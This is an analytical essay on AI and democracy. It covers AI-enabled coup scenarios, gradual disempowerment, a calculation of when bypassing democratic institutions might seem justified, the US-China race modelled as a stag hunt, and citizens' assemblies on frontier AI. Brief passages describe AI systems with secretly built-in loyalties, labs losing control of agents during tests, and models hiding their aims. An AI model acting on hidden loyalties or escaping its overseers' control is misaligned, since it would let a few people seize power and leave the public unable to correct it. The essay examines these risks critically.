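Coups have usually needed many helpers. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow him and officials to keep working afterwards, and any of them may refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the helpers' work. They describe three ways it could happen:

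- A leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that others then adopt.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups call for governments and companies to make AI systems obey the law rather than any individual, audit them for hidden loyalties and share access to the most powerful ones among several institutions. A developer preparing a pivotal act would do nearly the opposite, because it would need exclusive capabilities and systems that followed its own instructions. Even if the developer meant well, it would have built the means for a coup, which a less scrupulous successor could inherit.

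Citizens could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people in order to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer get their share of what the economy produced through wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure its citizens were represented. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them richer still. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

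Retired people are a partial counterexample. They have no labour to withdraw, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. But their votes count because officials, police and soldiers respect election results, and AI might eventually replace those people too. Oil-rich states are another comparison, since many of their governments can fund themselves with little taxation. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data that followed countries over longer periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or oil wealth came first.

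These arguments count against a bypass, because they suggest that anyone who took power this way would be less likely to be forced to give it back. They also weaken the case for relying on democracy. If elections restrain rulers partly because rulers need the people, elections may restrain them less just as AI becomes most dangerous. A legislature that waits until 2035 to regulate might no longer have the leverage to enforce its rules. Citizens who want lasting limits on AI therefore have a reason to demand them while governments and companies still depend on their work. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* published by Imagining the Digital Future, concludes that the most important step is an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. Governments would have to agree to the ban, so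 his pessimism leads him to favor more public action rather than a bypass.

### What a bypass has to assume

Someone who wants to act without democratic approval for the sake of safety needs at least four premises:

1. A catastrophe is likely unless someone prevents it.
2. Democratic institutions will fail to prevent it in time.
3. Whoever bypasses them will do better.
4. That person or group will give the power back afterwards.

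A rough calculation shows how the premises interact. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if democratic institutions stay in charge and *q* the chance if someone bypasses them. Let *k* be the chance that whoever takes power, having avoided a catastrophe, never returns it. Finally, let *s* be the harm of permanent tyranny, on a scale where a catastrophe is 1. The expected harm is then *p* under democratic institutions, and under a bypass:

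*q* + (1 − *q*) × *k* × *s*

The table uses invented figures and sets *s* at 0.5, so that permanent tyranny is half as bad as a catastrophe.

| Assumption | *p* | *q* | *k* | Harm under democracy | Harm under bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger, halved by the bypass | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Great danger, halved by the bypass | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Great danger, but the actor does no better | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
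| Great danger, halved, but power seldom returns | 60% | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

People who think catastrophe is very likely will be more tempted to bypass democratic approval, but fear alone does not justify doing so. Even when the danger is great, a bypass is worse than going through a legislature if the actor would do no better than the legislature or would almost certainly keep the power. This calculation omits the chance that democracy will decay anyway, which would somewhat strengthen the case for a bypass. It also omits the public's claim to be consulted.

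AI researchers disagree about the first premise, though many informed people accept it. Washington's failure to pass a law in 2026 gives the second some support. The European Union and California give it less support because they did pass laws, though weak ones. A slow start does not prove that institutions will still be failing when the danger arrives.

The third premise is much weaker because nobody has evidence for it. The main candidates to act alone are the leading AI companies and a few powerful governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of agents during tests in 2026, and they face the same competitive pressures that make legislatures hesitate. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for doubt, because the group that acts is likely to be the one most confident in its own judgement, and its judgement may not be the best.

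The fourth premise is at least as doubtful. Rulers sometimes give up emergency powers. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in June 1975, but she called an election for March 1977, lost it and left office. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but his regime kept renewing it. Both leaders still needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders. A ruler whose AI systems did that work could ignore a lost election, and no one else would have the means to enforce a promise to step down.

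## Citizens' assemblies on AI

People who want to bypass democratic institutions usually complain that legislatures are slow, ill-informed or controlled by industry. One alternative is to add a democratic institution with fewer of these faults, such as a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, propose a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. They argue that it could also help rival companies and governments trust one another enough to slow down.

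### The proposal

The assembly would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Choosing members by lot, or sortition, gives each person in a population a roughly equal chance of a place, according to the *Frequently asked questions* of a website on AI and democracy. Organisers normally send many invitations and then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, so that the members match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. There is no register of the world's population to draw from, so the organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate change picked 100 points on the map, favouring densely populated places. Local groups near each point recruited a few candidates, and a lottery chose one candidate per point.

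Choosing assembly members by lot is meant to remove some of the incentives that make legislators short-sighted. In Denizen's podcast *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, Chwalisz points out that members cannot run for re-election and need no campaign money, so lobbyists have less to offer them.

Landemore had already described how a worldwide process might work. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published that August, proposed three stages:

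1. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users ask them what AI should do and never do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a final global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), an earlier version of the idea, gave the UN a similar role and left the design and running of the assembly to others. The August plan gives the assembly no legal powers. Landemore compares its text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke.

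### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang describe a race between AI companies within a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

They compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare, because staying would mean going hungry.

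Invented payoffs show how this works for two countries. The table gives the first country's payoff, and the second country faces the same choice.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the first country thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will pace, its expected payoffs are:

pacing = 4*p*

racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. At 50%, pacing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the country races even though it would prefer that both paced. At 70%, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the decision, and an assembly could help build that trust.

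Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing, however likely the other side is to pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races even if it is certain that the other will not. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance does nothing, and only penalties or some other change in the payoffs would help.

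### Which game the AI race resembles

Many people think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, describes it that way and stresses that no third party can enforce cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

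Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to AGI. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, who may not be able to dominate everyone else. Racing might make sense if a country's rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China.

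Much of the disagreement depends on how bad each government thinks a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which racing toward superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The same risk can be added to the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose its payoffs are what each country gets if nothing goes wrong, and any race, by one country or both, has a 15% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves each with a payoff of −*L*. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 0.85 × 5 − 0.15*L*.

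| Loss from a disaster (*L*) | Value of racing alone | Chance of the other pacing needed to make pacing better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | No chance is high enough |
| 10 | 2.75 | 58% |
| 30 | −0.25 | 29% |
| 100 | −10.75 | 10% |

The game becomes a stag hunt once *L* exceeds about 1.7, and the more a country fears disaster, the less trust it needs to cooperate. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary is still in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he means it, the US government was not playing the game that Landemore and Tang describe at the time they published their essay. An assembly might help to change such beliefs by drawing attention to the danger, but that is a different task from reassuring governments that already fear it that others will cooperate.

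Roussel and colleagues favour a moratorium, and two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. But they accept that the conditions for it currently look limited. In their model, two nearly equal rivals tend to race because each fears the other will get there first. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other gambles on overtaking it. A two-by-two table with equal players leaves out this second problem, which is the one American officials worry about most.

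Washington may also be misjudging China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry's story of an AI race may rest on misunderstandings of China's aims for AI. If so, China is more likely to pace its AI development than Americans assume, and a trustworthy observer could be very useful. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

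Countries can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it again. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that a country that cheats faces a rival that races in every later round. Steady pacing is worth 4/(1 − *d*), while cheating is worth 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so pacing is better when *d* is above one-third. But a country that reached superintelligence first might put itself beyond retaliation, ending the game, so verification would have to catch cheating before the cheater's lead became decisive.

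### What a witness could add

Landemore and Tang think that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Companies have begun to provide some verification by promising to give outside evaluators access. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which is unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Members of an assembly drawn from the whole world would have no such ties to the companies.

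This would remove only one source of doubt. The members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so if the evaluators missed a secret training run, the assembly would miss it too. Governments have also created credible inspectors without a citizens' assembly. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs specialists from many countries to check nuclear sites, and it answers to its member states. The dialogue that the United States and China opened in September 2026 could lead to something similar for AI.

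The assembly would probably be more useful for deciding what the inspectors should look for. Somebody has to set a limit on how fast AI can advance, and Beijing would distrust one written in Washington or by an American company. Both sides might find it easier to accept a limit from a body that belongs to neither. The weak point is that the Chinese members would have to go home to a government that punishes dissent. If they could not speak freely, other countries would have reason to doubt the assembly's findings. Beijing might also suspect the organisers of Western bias.

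### Whether diverse groups judge better

An assembly that everyone trusted could still choose a disastrous pace for AI development. Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) responds to the general worry that democracies decide badly. It argues that democracy tends to find good answers as well as fair ones, because people with similar training make similar mistakes and a more varied group is more likely to include someone who notices them.

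The political scientist Scott Page has given part of this argument an exact form. When people estimate a number and average their guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

Suppose a hospital would need 30 days to recover from an AI cyberattack. Three engineers guess 20, 22 and 24 days, while a nurse, a network administrator and a shopkeeper guess 10, 30 and 44.

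| | Individuals' average squared error | Variance of guesses | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| Mixed group | 198.7 | 194.7 | 4 |

Individually, the members of the mixed group guess much less accurately, but their errors cancel out. This would not have happened if all three had guessed too low, as people might after hearing the same misleading briefing.

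Lu Hong and Page went further in 2004 with a theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals, because the best ones approach the problem in much the same way. The problem has to be too hard for any one person to solve reliably, and the members must have some competence, take different approaches and be able to recognise a better answer when somebody suggests it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was nearly trivial and that people had drawn far more from it than it proves. It does not guarantee that a real assembly will perform well. For example, members would struggle to recognise a better answer if the question were whether a test has shown that a model is hiding its aims, since specialists disagree about that.

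Condorcet's jury theorem, an older result, shows how a majority's accuracy depends on the competence of the individual voters. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. Lay people who know little about AI may do worse than chance if a common misconception misleads them, and adding more of them then makes the majority less likely to be right.

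One reply is to ask lay people only the questions they can answer. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 essay, describes assemblies as well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. It leaves diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, partly because assemblies are slow and the details may be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand.

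Deciding how fast frontier AI should advance involves both questions of values, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research, and technical questions, such as how much a six-month delay would reduce that risk. An assembly could decide that an annual chance of catastrophe above one in a thousand is unacceptable, but it would need experts to judge whether a given model exceeded that limit, and no one has a reliable way to calculate the chance. The members could at least decide who should bear the burden of proof and make the experts explain their disagreements in public.

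### Trials on AI

Companies and governments have already asked the public about AI in various ways. Most of the figures in this table come from Landemore's August essay.

| Year | Organiser | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta, with Stanford and others | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discuss harassment in virtual reality |
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on rules for a model |
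| 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Discuss chatbots and other generative AI |
| 2024 | Taiwan | 447 people | Propose measures against deepfake fraud |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Answer questions from an AI interviewer |

Anthropic's 2023 trial was the most direct attempt to let the public shape a model. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that the sample was roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. They did not debate each other, so the trial was closer to an elaborate survey than to an assembly.

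*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers turned the statements with the widest public support into a set of principles and trained a model on them. It compares this model with one trained on principles written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as disability and age, and performed equally well on language and mathematics. The public can therefore help write rules for a chatbot without making it less capable.

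The experiment had little lasting effect on Anthropic, however. The company took a principle about respect for disability rights from it for a later version of Claude. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it too never grew to match the company's reach.

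Taiwan's 2024 assembly got further because a government wanted to use its conclusions. Scammers were running advertisements with AI imitations of famous people. According to Tang, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who matched the population. They deliberated in groups of ten, with AI used only to facilitate, and members had to persuade everyone in their group before an idea could go forward. About 85% agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses from fraudulent deepfakes, and legislators from several parties then passed a law. This is the best evidence that an assembly can speed up AI legislation. But everyone already disliked fraud, and the only obvious losers were scammers and the platforms that sold them advertising.

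Taiwan has since held citizen forums on AI governance using Stanford software that helps moderate discussion, according to The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*. Anthropic's 2025 interviews reached far more people, in 70 languages and in a single week, but all of them already used Claude. A company can learn from such interviews what its customers hope for, though this falls short of a judgement by humanity on what risks to run.

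Another problem with scaling up in this way is that an AI model must summarise what millions of people have said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of 88 countries. The models' output often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any country surveyed. She suggests having several models check each other and breaking results down by region, but admits that a few companies would still control the models.

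### Whether governments follow the advice

Advocates cite Ireland most often. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair voted by 79% to recommend same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A second assembly, of 99 citizens and a chair, considered abortion, and in April 2017 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The following year 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In both cases the members backed a change that most voters later supported but that politicians had been nervous about putting to a vote.

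The record since then is less encouraging. An assembly on gender equality recommended changing what the Irish constitution says about families and care. The government weakened the wording on care, and in March 2024 voters rejected both of the government's proposed amendments by wide margins.

A government may reject or weaken an assembly's proposals when they are expensive, as happened in France. In October 2019, President Macron convened 150 citizens to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

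Rules on frontier AI would look more like the French case, because companies with a great deal to lose would lobby against them after the assembly ended. Ireland and France also had ways to act on their assemblies' advice. Ireland's assembly had a legal path to a binding vote, since changing the constitution requires a referendum, and Macron could at least send a bill to parliament. A world assembly would have neither option. It would also have to work quickly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay, reports that ten European panels have brought together about 2,000 citizens, and claims that such panels can keep up with technological change. But the French convention took nearly nine months, and if the length of tasks that AI can manage doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in that time.

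Landemore's answer to the lack of legal force is that states that refused to take part would damage their reputations, and might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. But somebody would have to impose those penalties. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could use it to put pressure on other states, but hardly anyone could do the same to them. Her comparison with the Universal Declaration also suggests that progress could be slow, since the treaties that gave legal form to most of the declaration took effect in 1976, 28 years after its adoption.

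Smaller bodies could have more power. Two that have been proposed could make real decisions, though neither could reassure China. Democracy Without Borders recounts that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once suggested that a citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's board. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes an American council of 100 citizens, serving two-year terms, that would choose three constitutions for AI models. The government would enforce these through its contracts.

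### Who steers the assembly

Organisers choose the question, the witnesses and the reading material, and each choice can influence the result. The French citizens were asked how to meet a target the government had set, so they could not easily reject the target itself. An assembly asked how fast companies should build superintelligence would likewise struggle to answer that they should not build it. The council of 100 citizens would train for three months with materials compiled by experts in government and industry, then choose from a pool of constitutions, some of them supplied by frontier companies.

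Campaigners can also steer an assembly. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, complains that a pilot in Paris mentioned safety only vaguely. It encourages readers with the right credentials to offer contributions to the programme, and suggests that well-read people might consider volunteering as members if the rules allow it. There is nothing wrong with wanting members to hear about catastrophic risk, but a company could also send experts and volunteers to promote its own views, and it could afford more of them. AI companies have also paid for some of the research on sortition and deliberation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics*.

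Organisers can reduce steering by letting opposing sides choose witnesses, publishing all the evidence, and allowing members to call their own experts or rewrite the question. They have less control over who turns up. People who accept an invitation to spend weekends discussing AI probably care more about it than those who ignore the invitation, even if the two groups match in age and income. A small assembly can also differ from the public by chance. If half the world wanted a halt, a random assembly of 100 would usually contain between 40 and 60 people who agreed.

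### Accountability to everyone else

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that letting a small assembly decide requires everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Members return to private life afterwards without facing re-election, which protects them from lobbyists but also leaves the public unable to hold them to account.

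Defenders of citizens' assemblies reply that the members are people like us, and reached the conclusions we would have reached with the same time and information. Lafont answers that the members are no longer like us after deliberating, because deliberation is meant to change them. Members also seldom agree with one another. If an assembly votes 60 to 40 for slower AI development, a citizen who did not take part cannot know which side she would have joined. David Estlund's challenge to experts also applies to assemblies: even if they are better informed than the public, they still have to explain why that gives them authority over it.

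*Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, similarly argues that her larger project of replacing elected politicians would rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". This criticism is less damaging to an assembly on AI that only advises, because elected governments would still make the decision and answer for it. However, a rival can rely less on an assembly with little power to hold anyone to an agreed pace.

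Lafont does see a use for assemblies. They can show the rest of the public what people think after hearing the evidence, and so start a debate that voters and legislators must settle. Opinion polls cannot do this well. They give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. An American assembly could hear the case for the FRONTIER Act, for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, and publish its reasons before Congress voted. It would need no treaty or permission, and members of Congress who disagreed with it would have to explain why to voters who could remove them.
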